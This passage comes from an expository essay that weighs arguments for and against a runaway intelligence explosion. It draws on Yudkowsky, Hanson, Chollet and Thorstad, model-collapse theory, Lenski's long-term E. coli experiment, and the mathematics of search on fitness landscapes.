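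Exponential growth may still be extremely fast if the cycle is short. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If none had been delayed, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplication. He expects an AI to begin with changes to its own software, which take effect immediately, and to leave slow investments such as chip factories until later.

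He also argues that engineers should find the curve easier than natural selection did. Organisms have evolved freely rotating wheels in only a handful of cases, one of them a molecule that helps cells store energy. Half a wheel is of little use, so evolution rarely produces a whole one, whereas an engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection made poor use of its head start of hundreds of millions of years.

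Even if every stage is easier for engineers than it was for evolution, the easiest stages may not be the same. Engineers might take eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach human level. Yudkowsky would find that astonishing, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, and human intelligence looks like "icing" on top of it. His view assumes that engineers will first reproduce what the two species share. As he acknowledges, chess programs beat people by methods that don't carry over to other tasks, so AI may acquire human abilities in a different order.

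### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's picture at length. Most of their exchange took place on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008, and Haggstrom (2013) describes the 730-page book that resulted. Hanson credits culture with much of human success. According to the research group AI Impacts, he thinks that language and cultural evolution grew out of several modest improvements to the brain, without a clear difference in its architecture. People then pulled ahead of chimpanzees because they could share discoveries and build on those of earlier generations.

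Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, supports this reading with the timing of humans' lead over chimpanzees. The first humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics and science as people do now, but nobody around them could teach them these subjects. The lead has grown gradually since then, and faster in recent centuries. If culture explains so much of it, we should not expect an AI that improves only its own algorithms to leap ahead of us the way we leapt ahead of chimpanzees.

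Yudkowsky considers the objection but doubts that the credit can be divided so neatly. Even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, he says, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He accepts that learning to accumulate knowledge was a threshold that a species crosses once, but doubts that humans have fully crossed it. The printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing. People still communicate slowly in words, while AIs might copy whole skills to each other. Solomonoff made a similar point in 1985, writing that it was better to have two experts in the same head than in the same room.

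In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that he had found the comparison with human evolution fairly compelling until he looked into the details. Part of the human leap, he argued, came from a sharp cultural shift that won't recur when people train AIs. Yudkowsky replied that AIs have advantages of their own, above all that one can run more and more of an AI, whereas brains don't scale up or join together. That may well be true, but it is a fact about computers, so evidence from human evolution no longer gives much support to an argument that relies on it.

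Both men expect large changes. Hanson has predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in between a month and a year. But he doubts there will be a "local" explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of one, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and its system rapidly improves from there. Hanson thinks that progress in complicated things, from organisms to industries, comes from many small improvements, which no single team is likely to produce.

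Yudkowsky's best point about this is that a lead can grow when improvements do not spread. No country gets far ahead of all the others, even though knowledge breeds more knowledge, because discoveries cross borders and poorer countries can catch up by adopting them. Hominid genes could not spread to chimpanzees, so the gap between them widened. An AI project might pull ahead in the same way if it kept its improvements secret or if its rivals' systems were too different to use them. If laboratories build similar systems and learn from one another, Hanson's picture is more likely.

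A later essay, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compares the predictions the two made in passing about the years before superintelligence and concludes that Hanson did a little better. ("FOOM" is Yudkowsky's word for a jump in ability over weeks or hours.) This is modest evidence for Hanson's general view of how AI develops, because the predictions cover only the period before the disputed jump.

### Whether evolution shows that people can build AI

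Another argument from human evolution is about whether people can build human-level AI at all, not how fast AI would improve afterwards. Evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, so people, who have forethought, should be able to produce it too. Chalmers uses this argument to support his first premise. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

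Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In one, evolution's success shows that the problem isn't extremely hard, and engineers may solve it by any method they like. In the other, engineers repeat evolution on a computer. To simulate all the nervous systems of a billion years within a single year, they would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16, and a century of further progress at the usual rate wouldn't have closed the gap. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, since natural selection also acted on other traits, such as immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

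Both versions assume that intelligence did not evolve through extreme luck, and our own existence can't establish that. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, everyone who wondered about the question would live on one of those planets and find that intelligence had evolved there.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. There would be vastly more such observers if intelligence evolved easily, so the assumption practically rules out the one-in-10^1000 case even without fossil evidence. Many think this conclusion is too strong for so little evidence. The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Every observer comes from a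 planet where intelligence evolved, so under this assumption we can't infer how hard that was from the fact that it happened here, and we need other evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from animals outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently. So did crows, one of which bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. No selection effect guarantees that observers will share their planet with clever octopuses, so these abilities are probably not extremely hard to evolve from a simple nervous system. The nervous system itself may have been extremely hard to evolve, since all these animals inherited it from the same ancestor, and the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence may have been too.

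The timing of evolution helps with that last step. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from Hanson, in which people have one hour to open a row of locks by trial and error. Some locks would take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Among the few people who finish, the hard locks all take about equally long, and the time left at the end tends to be about the same as the time spent on each hard lock. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, which suggests that evolution passed through only a few very improbable steps, spread over billions of years. On this model, at most one of them is likely to fall within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so the growth of hominid brains probably needed extraordinary luck no more than once.

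## The view that self-improvement meets diminishing returns

Few sceptics deny that an AI could improve itself. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines recursive self-improvement to include loops that only multiply the speed of progress and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Most sceptics expect one of these two kinds of loop. Some of their arguments imply that growth would never run away, while others imply only that runaway growth would reach a limit or start later.

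### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in a 2011 article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the article argues that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045. They thought that understanding the brain in time would take a massive acceleration of science, but that the work was getting harder, an effect they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their observation that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find.

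The argument implies that a singularity would come later, but doesn't rule one out. *The Singularity Isn't Near*, as excerpted in *Existential risk from AI*, says that one "might one day occur", but only after a very long time. We also can't infer from slow progress towards human-level AI how fast such an AI would improve afterwards.

The best reply to the premise that machines must wait for neuroscience is that people can build things they don't understand. Cannon (2011) suggests in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that brain scanning might let engineers simulate a brain without being able to explain it. Engineers have since built language models without a detailed theory of the brain, so the premise is out of date. A weaker version of the brake survives, because AI research may itself get harder as the systems become more complicated, whether or not they resemble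 brains.

### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the AI library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes it passage by passage. Chollet thinks a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, he argues, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had little to learn from. He thinks the usual argument for an intelligence explosion depends on imagining a brain in a jar that can become cleverer without any change around it. In his view, improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else.

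Chollet offers people with exceptionally high IQs as evidence. If intelligence gave proportionate power over the world, they should be solving its great problems, and mostly they aren't. It took a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and mathematics, to get as far as designing AI. He expects AIs to join this collective effort and speed it up no more dramatically than earlier tools did.

MIRI replies that differences between people are too small to tell us much. All humans have nearly the same brain, and we can't conclude that no human can build a rocket just because the cleverest chimpanzee can't. MIRI's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Within three days, without studying any human games, it surpassed the skill that humans had built up over many generations.

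Go is a favourable case for self-improvement, because the rules are fixed and the program can tell exactly who has won. A machine can't determine whether a drug works without data from real-world tests. Language models fit Chollet's view better, since they get most of their abilities from an enormous record of human culture. But they can absorb that record quickly, and a developer can then copy the trained model as often as it likes, while every human child has to start again. Chollet also wrote that all existing AIs were specialised in extremely narrow tasks, such as playing Go or labelling images, and this premise is no longer true.

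In an AI Podcast interview, François Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. MIRI tests this idea with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but get no faster computers for their experiments. It guesses that progress might then speed up fifty times instead of a thousand. Even if that figure is wrong, a bottleneck can remove most of a gain and still leave a very large one.

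### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet's most testable claim is that science is already a self-improving system, but its progress doesn't accelerate explosively. Discoveries provide tools for further discoveries, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet he argues that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

Chollet (2012) had proposed a mechanism five years earlier in *The Singularity is not coming*. The essay imagines a new field with a hundred possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort available, and choose whichever remaining discoveries give them the most impact. Averaged over a hundred runs, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

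Chollet concluded that science gets exponentially harder, so exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress. He then applied the same rule to an AI that rewrites itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but is worth only a fixed fraction of the one before, so the AI's total knowledge approaches a limit.

Chollet's own simulation doesn't support the constant factor. The second researcher achieves 39 per cent as much as the first, but the third achieves 79 per cent as much as the second. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which rise roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of researchers. That matches the case p = 0.5 in the model of Yudkowsky's argument, where a machine that does its own research improves linearly. So an AI working through Chollet's pool would make steady progress, without running away or stagnating early, until the good discoveries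 ran low.

Another assumption of the model is that a more intelligent AI works through the same list of discoveries faster but can't make discoveries that were out of reach before. Chollet accepts that new paradigms open up new discoveries, but says that the pool of paradigms is finite too. He allows that progress could be exponential for a while if the pool is large enough. He therefore argues against a permanent runaway but not a temporary one, and nobody knows how large the pool is.

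MIRI broadly agrees with the claim that science has progressed linearly in recent decades, but blames the way humans organise research. It also points out that world economic output has grown exponentially, contrary to Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system can be modelled that way. Unlike economic output, progress in physics has no agreed unit of measurement, so calling it linear is largely a judgement about which discoveries mattered. Chollet said in 2017 that mathematics was advancing little faster than in 1920. That judgement has held up poorly, because in 2026 AI systems solved several problems that had been open for decades, including the Navier–Stokes problem that Clark cited in his lecture.

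### Ceilings

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to theories of the brain, argued in 2008 that the size and speed of computers are limited. He thought a self-improving machine would reach those limits sooner than ordinary engineering would, but the result would be the same, so there would be no singularity.

A limit on capability rules out infinite progress, which almost nobody predicts, but it doesn't rule out runaway growth on the way to that limit. MIRI compares the reassurance to saying that a supernova isn't infinitely hot. Suppose the limit is a million times today's capability, or about twenty doublings away. At a steady two years per doubling, reaching it takes forty years. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, reaching it takes less than ten.

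The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, observe that improvement in any one technology tends to follow an S-curve. An S-curve has a ceiling, but their observation does not establish how high that ceiling is, which is what Kurzweil and Modis disagreed about. Growth that eventually levels off can also run away first, as world population did when it followed von Foerster's curve for centuries before slowing. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, lists a later book by Russell among the defences of the hypothesis, so it is evidently possible to accept both the S-curve and the singularity hypothesis.

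### Thorstad's case against the growth claim

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but he objects to what defenders of the singularity hypothesis say happens next. On his reading, they claim that self-improvement will make machines' general intelligence grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

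Thorstad stresses how strong the claim of rapid growth in intelligence is. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years, it would take twenty years. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim is initially so implausible that only very strong evidence could make it credible.

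There is some precedent for a sharp change of pace, however. By Hanson's estimates, the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. That makes another large speed-up less implausible, though a thousandfold rise within eighteen months would be far more extreme.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad accepts that AIs would be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, but he argues that they would face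 the same difficulty because it lies in the problem, not the researcher.

Self-improvement does seem to meet diminishing returns, but runaway improvement requires only that research capacity grows faster than difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes diminishing returns in its model and still finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing.

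The chip figures are a good example of how much depends on the comparison. Bostrom divides the design effort applied to a system by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence:

rate of improvement = design effort / recalcitrance

He supposes that a roughly constant effort has been doubling machine capacity every eighteen months. If so, recalcitrance has fallen in inverse proportion to capacity. Once a machine supplies design effort in proportion to its own capacity, growth becomes hyperbolic, with φ equal to 2.

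Thorstad rightly objects that the effort wasn't constant, but his conclusion that recalcitrance has been rising doesn't follow. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and so did the amount added each year. Effort rose only eighteenfold, so the effort per unit added fell more than 100,000-fold. Including the extra effort in Bostrom's model lowers φ from 2 to about 1.8, which still produces runaway growth.

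A stronger objection from Thorstad is that better hardware doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If a machine's design ability rose only with the logarithm of its hardware, the growing difficulty of finding improvements would eventually outweigh the gains in ability, even if that difficulty grew only at the modest rate seen in chips.

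His evidence comes from a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Part of this result depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 rating points always means that the stronger player is expected to score ten times as much as the weaker one, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent.

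Thorstad challenged defenders to produce a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and said nobody had. In 2025 the research organisation METR produced one. It measured how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Computing power for training also grew exponentially over those years, so the result isn't evidence of a self-improving loop. But it does count against the premise that exponential inputs produce linear gains at best.

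Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations also take time to build, and transistors are nearing physical limits, since the smallest are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. These constraints cap or delay growth, but a tenfold speed-up of AI research would still be a large event, even if it fell well short of an explosion.

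Chalmers had cited Turing to show that a small edge in ability can matter a great deal. Thorstad objects that Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet they designed no computer. Thorstad argues that defenders of runaway self-improvement have to make the case for it and haven't; he doesn't try to show that it is physically impossible. His position is stronger than outright denial because merely suggestive evidence wouldn't be enough to overturn it.

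### Training on one's own output

One recent argument does claim a proof. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, considers a language model that learns from text written by its predecessor. Let P be the distribution of real data, Q_t the distribution that model number t produces, and α_t the share of fresh outside data in the next model's training set. The next model then learns from the mixture

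P′_t = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

If the share of fresh data in each round, α, stays constant above zero and the learner is perfect, the models converge on the real distribution, because each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. When a tenth of the data is fresh, less than 1 per cent of the original error remains after 44 rounds.

If there is no outside data (α is zero) and each model fits a finite sample of its predecessor's output, the theorem shows that the expected entropy of the output, a measure of its variety, falls from one generation to the next. Rare outputs disappear first. An output with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of a thousand, and a model that copies the sample exactly will never produce it again. A companion theorem shows that as α_t approaches zero, the model's average output drifts at random, because there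 is less and less real data to correct it.

The argument depends on its assumption about outside data, which the first version of the paper stated too strongly. It held that any loop must fail if α_t, the share of outside data, approaches zero. But if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., a perfect learner's original error still shrinks to zero, whereas with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., half the error remains forever. The current revision allows the outside share to approach zero as long as its cumulative influence doesn't vanish. It also disclaims the view that neural networks can't generate a new proposition, which would have been hard to defend given the mathematics of 2026.

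Zenil treats independence from outside data as a requirement for a singularity. Good's argument does not include this requirement. An ultraintelligent machine could run experiments, read instruments and learn from its mistakes, as human scientists do.

Outside information can also come from a test. The first version of the paper already exempted tasks in which a formal, executable environment determines the right answer, and the revision says that self-play and proof checkers are not closed loops. Suppose a model writes a correct program one time in ten. A successor trained on everything it wrote learns the failures too. If a reliable test first discards the programs that don't work, the successor learns only from correct ones. The theorem therefore rules out runaway improvement for a machine that merely imitates itself, but it sets no limit on one that varies its designs and selects among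 them with a test that adds information the machine didn't have.

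## Whether selection by itself speeds up or slows down

A reliable test lets selection keep improving a design, but doesn't determine how fast the design improves. The longest controlled record of that pace comes from bacteria.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, from nearly identical ancestors. The populations live in flasks where the supply of glucose limits their growth. Each day researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete against their descendants.

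To measure fitness, researchers mix an evolved population with a rival whose colonies are a different colour, red or white. They count the colonies of each colour before and after the competition, then divide the evolved population's growth rate by the rival's. If the evolved bacteria double seven times while the rival doubles five times, their fitness is 1.4.

Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski published an analysis of 50,000 generations in 2013, comparing two curves. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the equations, in which w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

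hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Both curves rise more and more slowly, but only the hyperbola has a ceiling, at about 1.70.

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the hyperbola's predictions were too low. Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Fitness rose by 5.1 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000, whereas the power law had predicted 3.9 per cent and the hyperbola 1.3 per cent. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the original data with two measures of fitness, and the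 power law fitted slightly better under both. On the per-generation measure, it accounted for 70 per cent of the variation and the hyperbola for 68 per cent. Because the two curves are so close over 50,000 generations, the power law's better fit can't prove that fitness has no ceiling.

The power law has no ceiling, but it is very far from runaway growth. In the form dX/dt = gX^φ, its φ is about −9.5, so the fitter the bacteria become, the more slowly they improve. Fitness would first double after about 286,000 generations, or some 120 years of daily transfers. The next doubling would take about 170,000 years. Counting descendants instead of comparing growth rates makes the gains look larger, but each doubling still takes longer than the last.

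The slowdown may have occurred because the bacteria used up the most helpful mutations, or because a given mutation helps a fit bacterium less than an unfit one. Experiments have confirmed the second effect for some mutations. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that it is hard to distinguish between such explanations using the slowing curve alone.

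The experiment is still running. After three years in Texas it returned to Michigan State University, where the bacteria resumed growing on September 10, 2025, at generation 82,000. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reports that the laboratory froze the samples for generation 82,500 that November.

The smooth curve leaves out the experiment's most striking event. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to eat citrate, which is in the medium but which *E. coli* can't normally eat in these conditions. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), the flask became visibly cloudier with cells, although the bacteria at first used citrate inefficiently. Lenski and colleagues had to exclude this population from their measurements because the standard competition no longer worked for it.

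A new problem can also restart rapid improvement. In *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, bacteria in a medium short of nitrogen became 56 per cent fitter within 1,000 generations. The populations in Lenski's experiment took at least 20,000 generations to gain as much. Other bacteria in the study spent 1,000 generations in Lenski's medium and showed no significant gain. The slowdown therefore seems to come from adapting to the same problem for a long time rather than from losing the ability to adapt.

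What selection improves also depends on the kind of competition. Lenski's evolved populations outcompete their ancestor when the two share the same glucose, but *The stagnation paradox* points out that they produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, partly because their cells are larger.

### When evolution improves its own search

Evolution can change the way it searches as well as the organisms it produces. Three of the nine populations in the 2015 study had become mutators, bacteria with a much higher mutation rate, often because of a fault in the machinery that repairs copying errors. The fault can spread by accident along with a helpful mutation in the same bacterium. Mutators produce more variants, and earlier measurements showed that the mutator populations had gained fitness faster.

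The mutators' advantage was modest by the later stages. From generation 40,000 to 60,000, the three mutator populations gained 5.8 per cent in fitness on average and the other six gained 4.7 per cent, but a single population accounted for most of the difference. A mutator that moved along the power-law curve ten times as fast as its relatives would, in the long run, be about 24 per cent fitter than they were at the same date, but its progress would slow in the same way. To keep accelerating, it would have to keep raising its rate of useful mutations, and harmful mutations would rise too.

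Evolution may not find the best mutation rate. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* describes a theory in which selection favours ever higher mutation rates, in a self-reinforcing loop, until the population accumulates so much damage that it goes extinct. The study itself found that on rugged landscapes, mutation rates usually fell to a low value instead, below the best rate for long-term adaptation. Selection favours whatever helps soon, regardless of its effect a thousand generations later.

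The immune system can adapt to an infection within days by targeting its mutations. The cells that make antibodies mutate and compete, and the ones that bind best to the invader multiply. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, notes that enzymes raise the mutation rate of the antibody gene about a millionfold while largely sparing the rest of the genome. But the cells typically stop adapting after six to eight changes, and a better antibody doesn't make the next round of mutation more productive.

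Sex is a more general improvement. In a population that reproduces without it, helpful mutations in two lineages compete, and one is usually lost. Sex can combine both in one descendant. In 2016 Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai showed that yeast populations adapted faster when they regularly mated, partly because sex also separates helpful mutations from harmful ones in the same genome.

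The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified a series of "major transitions" in which evolution gained new ways to organise or transmit information. Genes joined into chromosomes, cells joined into animals and plants, and people acquired language. Some of these changes made possible designs that evolution could not have reached before, and they are the strongest biological evidence that a search process can improve itself. But the transitions came at irregular intervals over billions of years, and bacteria kept evolving without most of them. A list of transitions that ends with humans also has the same bias as Kurzweil's milestone chart.

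A lineage's long-term success depends on both its immediate fitness and its ability to evolve. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, short-term fitness predicted most, but not all, of the long-term outcome. A lineage that is better at evolving can therefore win eventually if it survives long enough for that advantage to matter.

### How quickly improvements become rare

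Mathematics can separate the difficulty of a problem from the peculiarities of bacteria. Suppose every design has a random score that is unrelated to its neighbours' scores, as on Kauffman's most rugged landscape. A program tries designs blindly and remembers the best so far. The nth design is equally likely to hold any rank among the first n, so it sets a new record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records in n tries is

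1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

The mathematics magazine Plus gives the results as 7.49 records in a thousand tries and 14.39 in a million, counting the first try as a record. *Records for the moving average of a time series* (2019) explains that the results are the same whether the scores follow a bell curve or some other continuous distribution. The program needs about 2.7 times as many tries in total for each further record, so it would have to become about 2.7 times as fast with each one to keep setting records at a steady rate.

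The number of records doesn't measure the size of the improvements, which can be enormous for some distributions even when records are rare. The kind of candidate the program produces can also change over time. *Records in a changing world* (Krug, 2007) models scores whose spread widens as a power of the number of tries, n, so that extreme results become more common. For two broad classes of distribution, the number of records still grows only in proportion to ln n or (ln n)². A better source of variation produces more records in the second case, but they still become rarer as the tries continue.

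Small steps don't get far on such a landscape either. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) describes a walker that moves to a randomly chosen fitter neighbour at each step. Each move leaves, on average, about half as many fitter neighbours as before, so the wait for the next improvement roughly doubles. With 1,000 sites that can change, the walker gets stuck on a local peak after about ten steps.

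Smooth landscapes allow much more progress. In a version of OneMax with 100 digits instead of eight, each digit has a one-in-a-hundred chance of flipping on each try. When k digits are wrong, the program needs at most about 272/k tries on average to find an improvement.

| Digits still wrong | Average tries per improvement, at most |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5 |
| 10 | 27 |
| 2 | 136 |
| 1 | 272 |

Starting with half the digits wrong, the program finishes in about 1,200 tries or fewer on average, while blind guessing would need around 10^30. Roughly two-thirds of those 1,200 tries are spent fixing the last ten wrong digits, because by then nearly every change damages a correct digit.

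Choosing a better mutation rate is not enough to avoid this. Lehre and Witt (2010) studied searches that alter one earlier candidate at a time and treat every position and digit alike. Even with the ideal mutation rate at every step, the number of tries such a search needs grows at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the length of the string. Methods that combine several candidates or use knowledge of the problem can do better.

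### Peaks too far away to reach

Theorists usually worry that a population will get stuck on a low peak, but the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev raised the possibility that some populations never reach any peak. On a smooth landscape with n genes, each with two versions, though, any uphill path reaches the top in at most n steps, because each gene has to change at most once.

Interactions between genes can make the path much longer. Kaznatcheev proved that even when each gene's contribution depends on just two others, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. If the length doubled with every two genes added, a landscape with 100 genes could require about a million billion steps. The climb can be slow even when there is only one peak. On some of these landscapes, every starting point has a path to the peak with fewer steps than there are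 genes, but a population that takes random uphill steps will usually miss it and take an extremely long time to arrive.

Kaznatcheev showed that if certain search problems have no efficient solution, as most complexity theorists assume, then no biological mechanism can find a local peak efficiently on every landscape. Sex, large mutations or some unknown mechanism might still find a shortcut on particular landscapes. An intelligent designer would face the same limit on the hardest landscapes, because the assumption applies to any procedure, not only biological ones.

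Kaznatcheev developed the argument in a 2019 paper in *Genetics*. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares a hard landscape to a maze. A population in the maze can keep improving almost indefinitely, but its gains shrink according to a power law much like the one in Lenski's experiment. This is a third possible explanation for the bacteria's slowdown. It also means that endless improvement alone is not evidence for a singularity, because an extremely slow search can produce it.

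These are worst-case results, and nobody has shown that living things or computer programs usually face such landscapes. When Kaznatcheev reviewed the experiments in 2013, the largest complete map of a real fitness landscape covered only six sites. But *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) proves that every uphill path can be exponentially long even when the parts interact in a very sparse, almost chain-like pattern.

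Between these extremes, the choice of search method can matter a great deal. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez describe a class of landscapes on which random uphill steps reach the peak quickly. On some of them, always taking the steepest available step is far slower. A machine that switched from steepest steps to random uphill steps on such a landscape could search far faster on the same computer, but it could make that switch only once.

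### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method is better than any other when we average over every possible problem. Suppose there is a finite set of designs, and methods A and B never test the same design twice. For any sequence of scores y₁, ..., yₘ,

Σ P(y₁, ..., yₘ | f, A) = Σ P(y₁, ..., yₘ | f, B)

where P is the probability of getting those scores, and the sum runs over every possible fitness function f.

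Averaged over all problems, a program that climbs towards better scores does no better than one that heads for worse ones. For example, if there are four designs, each either good or bad, there are 16 possible fitness functions. Suppose a program tests two designs and finds one good and one bad. Four of the 16 functions fit these results, and whichever design the program tests next is good in exactly two of them, so the results don't help it choose.

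This would prevent self-improvement if every possible fitness function were equally likely, because almost all of them assign scores with no pattern. In the real world, similar designs often have similar scores because the same physical laws apply to both. A wolf with slightly longer legs than its parents, for example, runs much like they do. Hill climbing relies on this pattern, so it works on such problems, and evolution could not have produced wolves if the pattern had been mostly absent.

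The theorem means that a machine can't become a better searcher for all possible problems. It has to become better suited to the problems it is given, by learning what they have in common. The language model in AlphaEvolve has done some of this by learning from human code which changes are likely to work. A singularity wouldn't require improvement on every possible problem, because a machine that was extremely good at problems in our world could transform it even if it did no better than chance on problems that never occur.

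### Search that tunes its own steps

Some evolutionary algorithms modify their own search. In the 1960s the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg helped develop evolution strategies, which improve designs described by adjustable numbers, such as the angles of a wing. Mutation changes each number by a random amount, and the program also adjusts the typical size of those changes, called the step size. Under Rechenberg's one-fifth rule, it increases the step size when more than a fifth of mutations improve the design and reduces it when fewer do. In other versions, each candidate has its own step size, which mutates and passes to its offspring along with the design.

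*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* explains that, in Fisher's model of adaptation, small mutations are more likely to help than large ones when an organism is near an optimum. Someone looking for a coin in a field has a similar problem. Steps of a metre are useful from a hundred metres away, but nearly all of them overshoot from a centimetre away.

The computer scientist Glasmachers notes that a search can become as slow as pure random guessing if it does not adjust its step size. With this adjustment, an evolution strategy achieves linear convergence on smooth, bowl-shaped problems, meaning that the distance to the best design shrinks by about the same percentage in each round. Selection has made a lasting improvement to the search process, but each halving of the error still takes about the same number of trials, such as 50 for the first and 50 more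 for the second.

Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, proved that comparisons alone can't do better than this. Suppose a program learns only which of two candidates scores higher. After n comparisons it has seen one of at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of results, so it can give at most 2ⁿ different answers. Let a design have d adjustable numbers, each between 0 and 1, with the best design possibly anywhere in that range. To locate it to within about ε, the program must be able to give roughly (1/ε)^d different answers. Therefore, ignoring small constants,

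n ≥ d log₂(1/ε)

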